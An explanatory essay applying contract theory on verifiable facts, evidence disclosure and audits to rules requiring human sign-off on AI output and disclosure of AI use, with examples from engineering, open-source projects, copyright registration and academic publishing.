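# Writing AI oversight rules only on facts that can be verified after the event

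## Facts that the parties know and facts that a court can establish

Rules for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) usually set out who must approve a system's output before anyone acts on it, and who pays if the output does harm. A regulation might require a qualified person to review each output, or place liability on whoever made the final decision. Somebody then has to find out afterwards whether the review took place or who made the decision. Some of these facts are easy to establish later, while others are nearly impossible to establish. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between people whose interests differ, has terms for this difference.

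A private fact is one that only one person knows, such as whether a reviewer thought about the document she approved. An observable fact is one that the parties to a relationship know, even if they could not convince an outsider of it. A verifiable fact is one that a court, an auditor or a regulator can establish after the event at acceptable cost and with acceptable error.

In *Getting the work done*, from CORE Econ's open-access economics textbook, a restaurant owner wants her staff to be pleasant to customers. She, the waiter and the customers can all tell whether he smiles, but it is hard to imagine a judge deciding whether she could withhold his wages because he had not smiled enough. The smile is observable to the people in the restaurant but not verifiable in court. The waiter's thoughts about the customers while he smiles are private.

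### An engineer signs a load calculation

Suppose a structural engineer works for a firm that uses an AI system to draft load calculations, which show whether a beam can carry the weight above it. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the developer that built it. The engineer receives a draft and signs it, and the builders go ahead. Her signature is a sign-off, a recorded act in which a named person approves an AI output before it takes effect.

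The draft is wrong 5% of the time. A careful check costs the engineer €200 of her time and catches 80% of the errors. Each uncaught error costs the building's owner €50,000. These figures are invented, but the issue is current. Legal experts quoted in Law360's *Architects Face Liability Risks Over AI Design Reliance* say that architects' growing use of AI is complicating questions of liability and changing how professional indemnity insurers judge risk. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has considered the case of an engineer who produced design documents with AI-assisted drafting tools and reviewed the design "at a high level".

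On these numbers, the check is worth making. If she signs without checking, the expected harm is 5% of €50,000, or €2,500 per calculation. If she checks, only one error in five gets through, and the expected harm falls to €500. So €200 of her time prevents €2,000 of harm, a net gain of €1,800. But she bears the €200 herself, while the €50,000 loss falls on others unless a rule makes her liable for it.

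A year later, an outsider could certainly establish that she signed the document, since her name is on it. They could also establish that the beam failed and roughly what the repair cost. It may take an expert witness to establish whether the calculation caused the failure, but engineers routinely investigate such things.

It is harder to prove how much of the draft she rewrote. A colleague at the next desk may have watched her rework half of it, or change nothing, and he may have told their manager, in which case all three know. But a judge might have only their conflicting accounts to go on, unless the software kept the earlier versions.

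Only the engineer knows whether she understood the calculation. CORE Econ's *Contracts, principals, and agents* points out that fully monitoring a worker's effort would mean observing her thoughts and intentions. An engineer who follows every step of the calculation may look much the same to an observer as one who skims it, and both leave the same signature.

### Moral hazard

Economists call the engineer's temptation moral hazard. It can arise when one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who cannot directly see what the agent does. The agent may then do what suits her, even if it leaves the two of them worse off overall. The theory covers more than contracts in the everyday sense. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmstrom's Nobel prize in economics, lists workers, chief executives and lawyers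 as possible agents, and regulators and public authorities as possible principals.

The standard response is to reward or punish a result that everyone can see, since the conduct behind it is hidden. But results are only a rough guide to conduct. In the engineer's case, 95 calculations in 100 do no harm even if she never checks them, and one in 100 ends in a failure even if she always does. A rule based only on whether the beam fails will therefore miss most cases in which she signed without checking, and will occasionally punish her when she did check. An engineer who dislikes risk will want compensation for that possibility.

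Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed how much effort is lost when a contract can depend only on results. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. With Holmstrom's numbers, the best contract based only on running time gets half the effort that would be ideal if the employer could watch the repairman work. Holmstrom also proved that any further information about the agent's conduct, however imperfect, can make both sides better off.

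That last result supports letting oversight rules draw on everything anybody knows about a review only if the parties can write the extra information into their contract and have it enforced. Holmstrom traced moral hazard to actions that "cannot be observed and hence contracted upon", but the word "hence" blurs the difference between observing an action and being able to contract on it. The waiter's smile is an example of the difference, because everyone sees it and no contract can usefully mention it.

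### Incomplete contracts

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguished facts that the parties know from facts that a court can establish. They wanted to explain why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Their explanation required a setting in which the parties hide nothing from each other but still cannot write a satisfactory contract.

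In their model, two firms sign an agreement, and each manager then puts effort or money into making the relationship work. Each sees what the other has put in, but this is "not verifiable (to third parties, such as the courts)", so the contract cannot reward it. Once circumstances have become clear, the managers bargain over whatever the contract left open and split the gain from agreeing equally.

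Their example is a power station built beside a coal mine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the station's manager could spend €60,000 worth of effort adapting the boiler to this mine's coal. This would raise the joint gain by €100,000, but would be worth nothing without the mine's cooperation. The effort is worth making, but she does not make it, because she will keep only half of the increase, €50,000, when the two sides bargain. The mine's manager knows exactly how much effort she made, but this does not help either of them because a court cannot verify it. If a court could, the contract could demand the effort, with a heavy penalty for falling short, and the problem would disappear.

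Economists call such a contract incomplete because it does not settle, in terms a court can enforce, everything that matters to the people affected. Hart (2017) remarked in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that lawyers had long known that real contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". Some gaps arise because the parties cannot foresee what will matter. The station needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can say at the outset that ash will be the one that matters ten years later. Other gaps concern facts that the parties could describe well enough but could never prove. These gaps are more troublesome for oversight rules because better drafting cannot fill them.

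Grossman and Hart concluded that when a contract cannot govern the conduct that matters, the key question is who has the right to decide what it leaves open. They called these rights residual rights of control and identified them with ownership. The owner of a mine, for example, chooses which coal to dig. A sign-off rule is somewhat similar. An enforceable rule cannot specify how hard an engineer must think, but it can easily require her approval before a calculation leaves the office.

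Oliver Hart and John Moore took the problem further in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account, a buyer and a seller sign a contract and then make investments that no court can verify. They both then learn what the trade would be worth to the buyer and what it would cost the seller, which no court can verify either, before they trade or decline to. Hart and Moore allowed the contract to require both sides to state formally what they had learned, but assumed that they could always renegotiate afterwards. Under that assumption, the best contract may be just a pair of prices.

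Hart and Moore's result depends on their assumption that outsiders cannot tell whether the seller has delivered the goods. Noldeke and Schmidt showed in 1994 that if outsiders can verify this one additional fact, a simple option contract restores efficient investment. This holds only in that version of the model. When each side's investment directly affects the other's costs or benefits, investment can again be inefficient.

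One objection to the whole approach is that well-designed penalties for false claims might lead the parties to reveal what they know but cannot prove. Hart accepted that such schemes work in theory but said he knew of no contract that used one. In 2016 the Academy judged that the debate over the theory's foundations had not been settled.

AI researchers have already used the idea of incomplete contracts for another purpose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract with the reward function that tells an AI system which results to pursue, and argues that designers cannot write a complete reward function, just as lawyers cannot write a complete contract. The agent in that paper is the AI system, and the problem is that its goals are misspecified, whereas in the engineer's case the agent is the person who signs.

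### Verifiability as a matter of cost

So far we have treated each fact as either verifiable or not. Economists' models often require this, but Grossman and Hart themselves called it a very strong assumption that none of the important variables could go into a contract. A court can check a firm's profits, which reflect part of its performance, and a buyer who cannot specify the quality of coal can at least specify the tonnage.

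Sanchirico and Triantis (2004), in *Evidence Arbitrage*, treat verifiability as the cost of proving facts to a court, and study what happens to contracts when people may fabricate the proof. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Harnessing Litigation by Contract Design*, describe economists' working definition, under which a fact is nonverifiable when proving it costs more than the improvement in incentives is worth. The same fact can therefore be verifiable or nonverifiable under this definition, depending on how often somebody has to prove it.

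Suppose an expert could reconstruct, for €3,000, whether the engineer really checked a given calculation. Requiring this for every sign-off would be absurd, since the check is worth only €1,800. But suppose the expert is called in only after a beam has failed, which happens once in 100 calculations if engineers do check. The cost then averages €30 per calculation. Provided the prospect of the expert's visit is enough to make her check, the fact has become cheap to verify because it has to be proved only after a failure, not at every sign-off.

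Scott and Triantis also think that dividing facts into verifiable and nonverifiable misdescribes what courts do. Judges rarely measure effort directly. They look at proxies, such as profits as a sign of effort or audited accounts as a sign of cost, and accept some loss of accuracy in return for cheaper proof. The result also depends on which side carries the burden of proof. This explains why commercial contracts contain many vague promises that would not be worth writing if the simple theory were right. The criticism is fair, and it means that "reasonable review" is not an empty phrase merely because no one can observe what the reviewer was thinking. But it does not settle how good the proxies for review are.

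More recent theory treats provability as something that people design and pay for. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) models a principal who bears costs beforehand in drafting terms that distinguish one action from another, and afterwards in producing evidence. In this model, even small drafting costs lead to coarse contracts, which use a limited number of categories where a continuous scale was possible. Evidence costs alone do not have this effect. Higher stakes do not necessarily call for finer distinctions either, which may be why billion-dollar contracts still rely on phrases like "best efforts". A rule as crude as one that recognises only "signed" and "not signed" was therefore not necessarily drafted carelessly.

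### A rule that counts only verifiable facts

For AI, this suggests making the duty to sign off and liability for harm depend only on facts that an outsider can verify. For the engineer, those facts would be her signature and the state of the beam. How much of the draft she rewrote and how well she understood it would not affect her legal position, whatever her colleagues knew or suspected.

The case for writing rules only on verifiable facts is stronger in oversight than in the economists' setting. The two managers beside the coal mine saw each other's conduct and could renegotiate when things went wrong. The owner of the building never saw the engineer at work and had no agreement with her, so he can rely only on what he can prove.

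To judge the proposal, we first need to know which criteria remain reliable when they are self-reported. A self-report is a person's statement about their own conduct that affects how they are treated. If liability were lighter for engineers who reviewed thoroughly, and the evidence of thorough review were a box they ticked, an engineer could tick the box without spending the €200 that a review costs. Verifiable facts should be more reliable, but the engineer also produces her own signature, which establishes little more than that she signed.

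The proposal also leaves out some of what people care about most in a review. Two engineers' beams might both fail, though one engineer spent the €200 and was unlucky and the other never opened the file. Their colleagues know which is which, but the two are in the same position under a rule that covers only the signature and the beam.

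## What makes a fact provable: evidence, audits and penalties

A judge deciding whether the engineer checked her load calculation has only the evidence the two sides bring him, such as the signed document, a file history or a colleague's testimony. Economic models of contracts usually assume a list of facts that a court can verify and let payments depend on those facts in any way the parties like. Bull and Watson (2004), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, objected that courts act on the evidence people present. Whether a fact is verifiable therefore depends on which evidence exists and who has a reason to present it.

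### Documents that exist only in some situations

Bull and Watson's model has four stages. Two people sign a contract. They do business together, and both see how it turns out. Each then gives the court as many or as few of their documents as they like. Finally, the court orders one to pay the other the sum the contract specifies for that set of documents. A document can be any item of evidence, including an object or a witness's testimony, and the only thing that matters about it is which situations it exists in.

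Their example is a debt. A debtor who paid has a receipt and a cancelled cheque. If she did not pay, the creditor may have a notice from the bank that her cheque bounced. Either way, she can find a friend to testify that she paid, and the creditor can find a colleague to testify that she did not. Both testimonies are "cheap", the term for a document that is available in every situation. The receipt, the cancelled cheque and the bank's notice are hard evidence, meaning documents or records that a person can produce only if certain facts are true.

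Hard evidence is of little use if the person who holds it would rather hide it. Suppose a builder owes his client €1,000 if he finishes late, and the only proof of lateness is a dated note in the builder's own files. He will not produce it. The penalty would work if the client had the note. It would also work if the builder had a document that exists only when he finishes on time, such as a dated completion certificate, because the contract could make him pay unless he showed it.

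If the builder shows the certificate, that is positive evidence that he finished on time. If he doesn't, that is negative evidence. It suggests he was late, since a punctual builder would have produced the certificate. Negative evidence is weaker because it depends on what a punctual builder would have wanted to do.

Bull and Watson proved that a contract can leave a person better off in situation A than in situation B if and only if she has a document that exists in A but not in B, or the other side has one that exists in B but not in A.

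To see why, suppose neither of them has such a document. Then she can submit in B everything she would have submitted in A, and he can submit in A everything he would have submitted in B. One possible court file contains her papers from A and his papers from B. She can create that file in B by submitting her papers from A, so in B she must receive at least what she would be paid on that file. He can create it in A by submitting his papers from B, and since he pays whatever she receives, in A she must receive at most that amount. So no contract can give her more in A than in B.

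Courts can only partly solve this problem by forcing people to hand over evidence. In American discovery, each side requests documents from the other. If courts could enforce every legitimate request, it would not matter who held the evidence. But a judge who does not know what happened cannot distinguish a person who is hiding a document from a person whose opponent has asked for one that never existed. The judge can therefore enforce a request only when he knows that a document of that type always exists.

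Collecting more statements does not help much either. *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability* (Bull and Watson, 2000), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which three people all know what happened. The contract requires the third to pay €1 (the currency is added here) to each of the others if at least two of the three state that a certain event took place. If all three are expected to tell the truth, none of them gains by lying alone. But the third person can offer the second €1.50 to keep quiet along with him. The second then gets €1.50 instead of €1, the third pays €1.50 instead of €2, and the contract fails. Anyone can make the statement whether or not it is true, so it is useful as evidence only if nobody buys silence.

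### "I checked" and "I did not use AI"

The engineer can easily sign her name or tick a box to say she checked the calculation, even if she didn't. A corrected error is better evidence. If the draft had the wrong beam length and the final version has the right one, somebody or something must have caught the mistake. But on the figures assumed earlier, only four careful checks in 100 lead to a correction, so an honest engineer will usually have none to show. She could write out her own calculation every time, but an AI system could write that for her.

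Her employer might instead have evidence that she did not check. If the software recorded that she signed a forty-page calculation ten seconds after opening it, she almost certainly did not read it. Such records would expose the most blatant cases, but she could avoid detection by leaving the file open for a while before signing. Some of these documents are useful, but none exists in every case where she checked and only in those cases. Better logs and planted errors (known mistakes placed among real items to measure whether a reviewer catches mistakes) are attempts to create a record that does.

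"I did not use AI" is harder to prove, because any ordinary document that supports the statement could also exist if it were false. A writer who worked alone may have notes, rough drafts and an editing history, but a writer who used AI could produce all of these too, for instance by retyping the system's output from another screen and revising it along the way.

A person who used AI can easily prove it by showing the conversation, but it is harder to prove that one did not use it. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) illustrate this kind of asymmetry with a piano in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*. Someone who can play can prove it by playing a sonata, but someone who cannot play has no way to prove that, because a good pianist can also bang on the keys.

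Under the condition above, a rule can easily favour people who used AI, because they will gladly hand over the proof. A rule can favour people who did not use AI, or penalise those who did, only if somebody else can prove use when it occurs, because users have every reason to hide the evidence. The company that supplied the AI system might have records, but an investigator would need to know which company to ask. Programs that try to recognise AI-written text are unreliable.

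### When silence counts as bad news

Investigators may not need to force people to hand over evidence, because if honest people volunteer theirs, everyone else's silence may be informative. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, and Ben-Porath and colleagues set it out step by step.

Suppose five engineers carry out reviews of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each can prove the quality of her own review, and a client pays more the better he believes the review to be. If nobody proves anything, he assumes the average, which is 3, so the engineer with a 5 proves hers. The average among the rest falls to 2.5, so the engineer with a 4 proves hers too. The average then falls to 2, and the engineer with a 3 does the same, followed by the engineer with a 2. The engineer with a 1 has nothing to gain by proving hers, but the client can infer its quality from her silence. Economists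 call this process unravelling.

An American court reasoned similarly in *State v. Simons* (1845), which Bull and Watson discuss. Simons was accused of selling spirits without a licence. The prosecution offered no evidence that he lacked one, but the court inferred this from his failure to produce it. The inference was reasonable because a licensed seller could easily have shown his licence and had every reason to do so.

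The argument fails when honest people may also lack proof, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose that 100 of 200 engineers check their calculations, and that a corrected error is the only available proof of a check. If four engineers can show one, the silent group contains 96 who checked and 100 who did not. The chance that a silent engineer checked is then 49%, compared with 50% before anyone came forward. The client learns almost nothing from an engineer's silence, and so cannot distinguish the careless engineers from the careful ones who lack proof.

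If 90 of the 100 careful engineers had proof, only ten of the 110 silent engineers would have checked. Silence would then be strong evidence of neglect, but treating it as conclusive would condemn the ten who had checked but couldn't prove it.

Proof may also cost more than it is worth. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model assumes that people can prove what they know but must pay to do so. An engineer who would earn an extra €100 by proving that she checked will not spend €150 on the proof, so some engineers who did check will choose to stay silent.

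Rules with only two outcomes, such as "approved" and "not approved", raise a further difficulty. Suppose the client in the example with five engineers does not adjust the fee but accepts any review he expects to rate at least 2.5. The average is 3, so he will accept a review from an engineer who proves nothing. The best engineer then gains nothing by offering proof, so unravelling may not start. The client can start it by announcing that he will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, but that is fair only if all the good reviewers have proof.

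### Auditing what people claim

When honest people cannot prove what they did, an outsider can investigate. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe this as reversing the property rights over evidence. The investigator no longer needs the person's consent to get the evidence, but somebody has to pay for the investigation.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked when such investigations are worth their cost. In his model, a business owner raises money from an investor, and only the owner knows how much the business has earned. The owner can reveal the figure by paying for an audit, which is always accurate.

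Without an audit, a business owner's payment to his investor cannot depend on his earnings, because he would always claim whatever earnings led to the smallest payment. So the contract sets a fixed payment, which he can reduce only by asking for an audit and showing that he did badly. This is roughly how a loan works, since a borrower has to open his accounts only if he says he cannot repay in full. Insurance with a deductible is similar, because the policyholder bears small losses himself and the insurer investigates only claims for large ones.

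In oversight, auditors can therefore concentrate on statements that benefit the person making them. If liability is lighter for an engineer who checked, her claim that she checked may need an audit, but an admission that she didn't does not.

Townsend also found that auditing every such claim is wasteful. If an audit is certain, a business owner who has done well is strictly worse off lying than telling the truth. The parties can therefore slightly reduce the chance of an audit without tempting him to lie, and save some of the auditing cost. Townsend regarded this as a major criticism of the fixed audit rule used in the rest of his paper. He noted that government agencies already make the timing of bank audits somewhat random.

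Random audits work only if people believe they will happen. When audits keep everyone honest, each one costs money and finds nothing, so the auditor is tempted to skip it. People who foresee this will start to lie. Ben-Porath and colleagues make this point about a manager who must decide which department gets a resource and can pay to check the departments' claims. The manager does better if he can commit in advance to checking. A regulator might make that commitment with a fixed quota of audits.

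Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, applied similar reasoning to people who report their own offences. As an invented example, suppose inspectors examine one firm in ten and the fine for a chemical spill is €10,000. A firm that has a spill and says nothing will pay €1,000 on average. If the authority lets it confess and pay €1,000 or slightly less, the firm has no reason to stay silent. Firms will take about as much care to avoid spills as before, but inspectors no longer need to examine the ones that confess. Firms that confess also know what they will pay, which matters if they dislike risk.

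In Kaplow and Shavell's model, when offences differ in seriousness, the people examined most often under the best scheme are those who report having done nothing wrong. An engineering firm could similarly set a moderate penalty that always applies when an engineer admits that a calculation went out unchecked, and direct its audits at engineers who say they checked.

### The condition for truthful reports

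Auditors make mistakes. Suppose the engineer has to state that she checked each calculation before it leaves the office, and an auditor investigates a proportion *a* of these statements. When the auditor investigates a statement, he finds against her with probability *d* if she did not check, and wrongly finds against her with probability *f* if she did. Either finding carries a penalty *F*. If she skips the check and says she made it, she saves its cost, *g*.

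If she skips the check and lies, she expects to lose *adF* in penalties. If she checks and tells the truth, she spends *g* on the check and still expects to lose *afF*, because the auditor may get it wrong. She will check and report truthfully if the honest course costs her no more than the dishonest one, that is, if *g* + *afF* ≤ *adF*. Rearranging gives

*a*(*d* − *f*)*F* ≥ *g*.

Kaplow and Shavell derived the same condition, in different notation, for people deciding whether to commit a harmful act. The important term is *d* − *f*, which measures how much more likely the auditor is to condemn a liar than an honest person.

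For the engineer, *g* is €200. The table shows the smallest penalty that keeps her honest under audits of different quality, and what an engineer who always checks and tells the truth loses on average per calculation.

| Audit | Penalty if 10% of statements are audited | Penalty if 50% are audited | Average loss to an honest engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1 | €2,500 | €500 | €25 |
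| *d* = 0.3, *f* = 0.2 | €20,000 | €4,000 | €400 |
| *d* = *f* | No penalty works | No penalty works | Not applicable |

With the accurate audit and a 10% chance of being audited, the honest engineer faces a 1% chance of losing €2,500, which is tolerable for a system that keeps her colleagues honest. With the weak audit, she has a 2% chance of losing €20,000, which costs her €400 on average, twice what she spends on the check. When *d* equals *f*, the audit is as likely to find against her if she did the check as if she skipped it, so a larger penalty gives her no more reason to do it.

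The last column does not depend on how many statements the auditor examines, because when the penalty is just large enough, an honest engineer's average loss is *gf*/(*d* − *f*), which does not include *a*. More audits allow a smaller penalty for each finding, which helps people who dislike risk or could not pay a large fine, but only a more accurate audit reduces the average loss for honest people.

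Audit accuracy matters even more when penalties are capped. If the engineer could pay at most €5,000, the accurate audit would have to cover 5% of statements and the weak audit 40%.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, explain why both types of mistake weaken deterrence. Missed violations reduce the expected penalty for breaking the rule. Wrongful findings reduce the benefit of obeying it, since people who obey may be penalized anyway. A legislator could restore deterrence by raising the penalty, but this would put innocent people at greater risk, and usually far more people obey a rule than break it. Wrongful findings can also drive people out of useful activities or lead them to take excessive precautions to avoid looking guilty. An engineer facing the weak audit might give up this kind of work, or spend hours on paperwork that does not improve the beam.

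Kaplow and Shavell note in a footnote that if their scheme works perfectly, all the guilty confess, so everyone the authority punishes for a false report is innocent. Likewise, once the penalty leads every engineer to check, the only ones left to punish would be those the auditor has misjudged. The authority would still have to punish them, because otherwise the threat would stop working.

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) asked how few audits are enough if honest people must never suffer. Their example is a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can call some in for a supervised retake. The teacher chooses a cutoff, say 50 out of 100. Anyone who reports 50 or less gets 50 and faces no retake. Anyone who reports more gets the reported score unless a retake contradicts it, and the chance of a retake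 rises with that score.

If the worst grade the teacher can give a liar is zero, she has to retest 44% of the students who report 90. A student who falsely reports 90 then expects a grade of 50, which he could have had without lying. If the teacher can go as low as minus 100, she needs to retest only 21% of them. Meir and colleagues proved that no other scheme satisfying their requirements does better than this family. Under these schemes, however, weak students get higher grades than they deserve.

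This result assumes that a retake reveals the student's true level exactly. In practice, a student whose usual level is 80 may score 75 on the retake, so a teacher who punished every discrepancy would punish honest students. For noisy retakes, the researchers built other schemes using proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give people their best expected score when they report honestly. These schemes balance accuracy and the number of retakes well, but not necessarily in the best possible way.

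### Reporting which AI model is in use

A similar problem arises when a company tells its insurer which AI model it uses. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) considers insurance for AI agents, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds. The terms depend on how reliable the model is, so a company might declare a reliable model and then run a less reliable one.

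In Chen's scheme, the insurer records how often the agent produces malformed instructions or attempts destructive actions, and compares the results with what it would expect from the declared model. If they do not match, the company pays a penalty. Chen proved that companies have no reason to lie if, for every possible lie, the penalty is at least the gain from the lie divided by the probability of detecting it. That probability covers both the chance of an audit and the chance that the audit succeeds. Chen's condition is the condition for truthful reports with *f* set to zero, because Chen assumes that the insurer never flags a truthful declaration.

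A less profitable lie can require a larger penalty to deter if it is harder to detect. Suppose one company could gain €10,000 by falsely declaring that it runs a certain model, with a 50% chance of detection. A penalty of €20,000 would deter it. Another company could gain only €3,000 from the same false declaration, but the model it actually runs is so similar that the chance of detection is 5%. Deterring it would take a penalty of €60,000. If detection were impossible, no penalty would be large enough.

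The assumption that honest companies are safe is strong, because the insurer judges from a sample of behaviour, and samples can vary widely. In Chen's own figures, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced malformed instructions in all six runs of a pilot, but its measured failure rate in a larger follow-up was about 36%. An insurer who expected 36% and saw only the pilot might have accused an honest company of lying. With *f* above zero, the penalty would have to be higher, and honest companies would bear part of the cost.

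Even so, auditing which model is in use is more promising than auditing whether an engineer paid attention. Everything the model does leaves traces of its identity, and the insurer can collect more of them by observing it for longer. Collecting more of the engineer's signatures does not show what she was thinking when she signed.

### A test for proposed criteria

Before making approval or liability depend on a claim, a rule-maker can put the claim through four steps.

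1. Look for a document that honest people almost always have and dishonest people cannot produce. If there is one, the rule can require it and count its absence against the person, as the court did with Simons's licence.

2. Failing that, find out whether somebody else has a document that exists only when the claim is false. That person also needs a reason to produce it. An employer who would share the liability may prefer to lose the record.

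3. If neither document exists, measure how well auditors can tell true claims from false ones. For "I checked", this could mean asking some engineers to check a set of calculations and others to sign without checking, and then giving the auditors both sets without saying which is which. The results give estimates of *d* and *f*. The rule-maker can then work out the necessary penalty, *g*/(*a*(*d* − *f*)), and the average loss to honest people, *gf*/(*d* − *f*). The claim fails if people could not pay the penalty, or if the loss would drive careful people out of the work.

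4. If the claim fails, improve the audit or stop asking. Chen gives the insurer the same choice when a lie is profitable and undetectable: find a better method of detection, remove that declaration from the menu, or accept that some companies will lie.

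## Rules that ask how much a person contributed

Many current rules on AI are contribution-based, meaning they depend on how much of the work a person did, or which part. A journal may want to know whether a model drafted a paper, and a software project may refuse code that no human wrote. Usually, the only people who know the answer have something to lose by giving it. An honest person seldom has a document to prove their answer, as with the claim "I did not use AI".

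### Disclosure duties, limits and partial bans

The most common rule of this kind requires the author to disclose whether AI helped and what it did. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 118 with a policy on AI contributions. By their count, 60 of the 118 require disclosure. That count is slightly high, since one of their examples, the Electron project's policy, only says "We encourage disclosure". The programmer who submits the code has to make the disclosure, and the consequences of reporting AI use vary. The Deno project promises no penalty for using AI tools. Other projects use the disclosure to decide how to review the code, which may mean a slower or stricter review.

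Rules that depend on how much of the work AI did usually set a vague threshold. Contributors to Hugo, a program for building websites, must disclose AI use if it generated a "substantial part" of their contribution, and the NewPipe project generally prohibits AI for "larger code changes". Each contributor has to decide whether her own work is above the threshold, and if she decides it is, she may have to disclose the AI use or lose the chance of having the work accepted.

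A number would look more precise, but somebody would have to choose what to count. Suppose an AI system drafts a forty-page load calculation and the engineer corrects one figure, the length of a beam that would otherwise have failed. Counting pages would put her contribution near zero, although it was the most important part for keeping the building up. The ZeroClaw project avoids this problem by telling contributors they need not declare a ratio of AI to human lines.

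Other rules ban AI from one part of a task and allow it in the rest. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had such a rule in 2026 for peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two policies. The conservative policy banned all use of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, by reviewers. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use an LLM to understand a paper or polish their own wording, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses or to write the review.

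Reviewers agreed to their policy in advance, and under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, those who broke it risked having every paper they had submitted rejected. A partial ban is harder to enforce than a complete one, because the reviewer's private conversation with a model may be the only evidence of whether the model polished a criticism or supplied it.

### Copyright registration in the United States

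In American copyright law, how much a person contributed to a work can affect what she owns. The US Copyright Office registers only what human authors create. Under its March 2023 guidance, applicants must disclose AI-generated material, explain what a human contributed, and exclude from their claim any AI-generated part that is more than trivial. An applicant who answers honestly gives up the exclusive right to the parts she identifies. The guidance was an early step in a wider inquiry, which drew more than 10,000 comments and led to the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

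For example, the US Copyright Office first registered the whole comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but reopened the case after finding the author's social media posts about using an image generator. It then protected the text and the arrangement but not the AI-generated images, as Mills (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*.

Copyright still requires a human author. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place a ruling that AI systems cannot hold copyright. Mills adds that selecting and modifying AI output can count as human input, but writing prompts alone does not. Artists still register works they make with AI, and one of them, Kent Keirsey, describes the experience in Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026).

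A false application does not always have consequences for the applicant. Under the Copyright Act, a registration remains valid despite an inaccurate statement unless the applicant knew it was inaccurate and the office would have refused registration had it known the truth. People have little reason to check the application if nobody copies the image. If the artist sues someone for copying it, the defendant has a strong reason to prove both conditions and can demand the artist's files, but he still has to prove what the artist knew, which is a private fact.

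### Declared use and estimated use

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, compared how much AI use authors declare with estimates of how much they use. Of the 5,114 leading journals in the study, about 70% had an AI policy, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. Only 27 journals banned AI outright. He and Bu estimated AI use from the wording of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025, and searched the full text of a smaller sample for declarations. Of the 75,172 papers in that sample published since 2023, 76 (about 0.1%) declared that AI had helped with the writing.

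The declared share rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but estimated use was then about 40 times as high. He and Bu interpret this to mean that 40 papers show signs of AI use for every one that declares it.

That ratio is only a rough guide, because it compares two different measures, an estimated share of AI-written content and a share of papers. The search covered the methods and acknowledgements sections, although many journals ask for the statement just before the references. The estimates also cannot distinguish light polishing, which some journals let authors leave out, from wholesale drafting, and they hold only for large groups of papers. Still, the gap is probably too wide for these problems to explain fully. Even if the true ratio were only ten to one, nine in ten users would not be disclosing their use of AI.

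AI-written text grew as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. Some of the policies may have been too recent to have an effect.

Authors disclose AI use much more often when the form has a place for it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use in 2026 and said it would reject papers that used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found a statement on AI use in 64% of the 19,525 submissions they examined.

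Most of these statements disclosed very little. About 96.5% mentioned editing the text, while 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, the use that 109 researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey considered most in need of disclosure. Editing may be more common. But 95 submissions contained the same statement word for word, and shared authors did not explain the repetition. That statement, which an AI-text detector classified as AI-generated, said the LLM had played no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design.

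ICLR made the section compulsory for 2027. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the statements in 160 of the submissions and found none in which the authors reported using no AI. In 61 papers, the authors reported help only with the text and similar tasks, such as literature searches. In another 37, they also reported help with code, and in a further 37, help with the research itself. In 24, they reported that AI had done some of the research largely on its own. A compulsory question may therefore draw out more disclosures than a voluntary one, although the two studies sorted the statements differently and neither could check whether they were true.

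Under-reporting also occurs outside academia. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees said they used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy. More than half said they had hidden their AI use and presented its output as their own.

### The price of an honest answer

One reason people don't disclose using AI is that doing so can damage their reputation. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people judged supervisors, professors, analysts and others who did or did not disclose using AI. Those who disclosed it were less trusted, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use.

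The last finding gives people some reason to admit AI use, but only if they expect somebody to find out. Suppose admitting it lowers trust in an analyst by 2 points on some scale, and being exposed would lower it by 6. If she cares only about her reputation, she does better to keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three.

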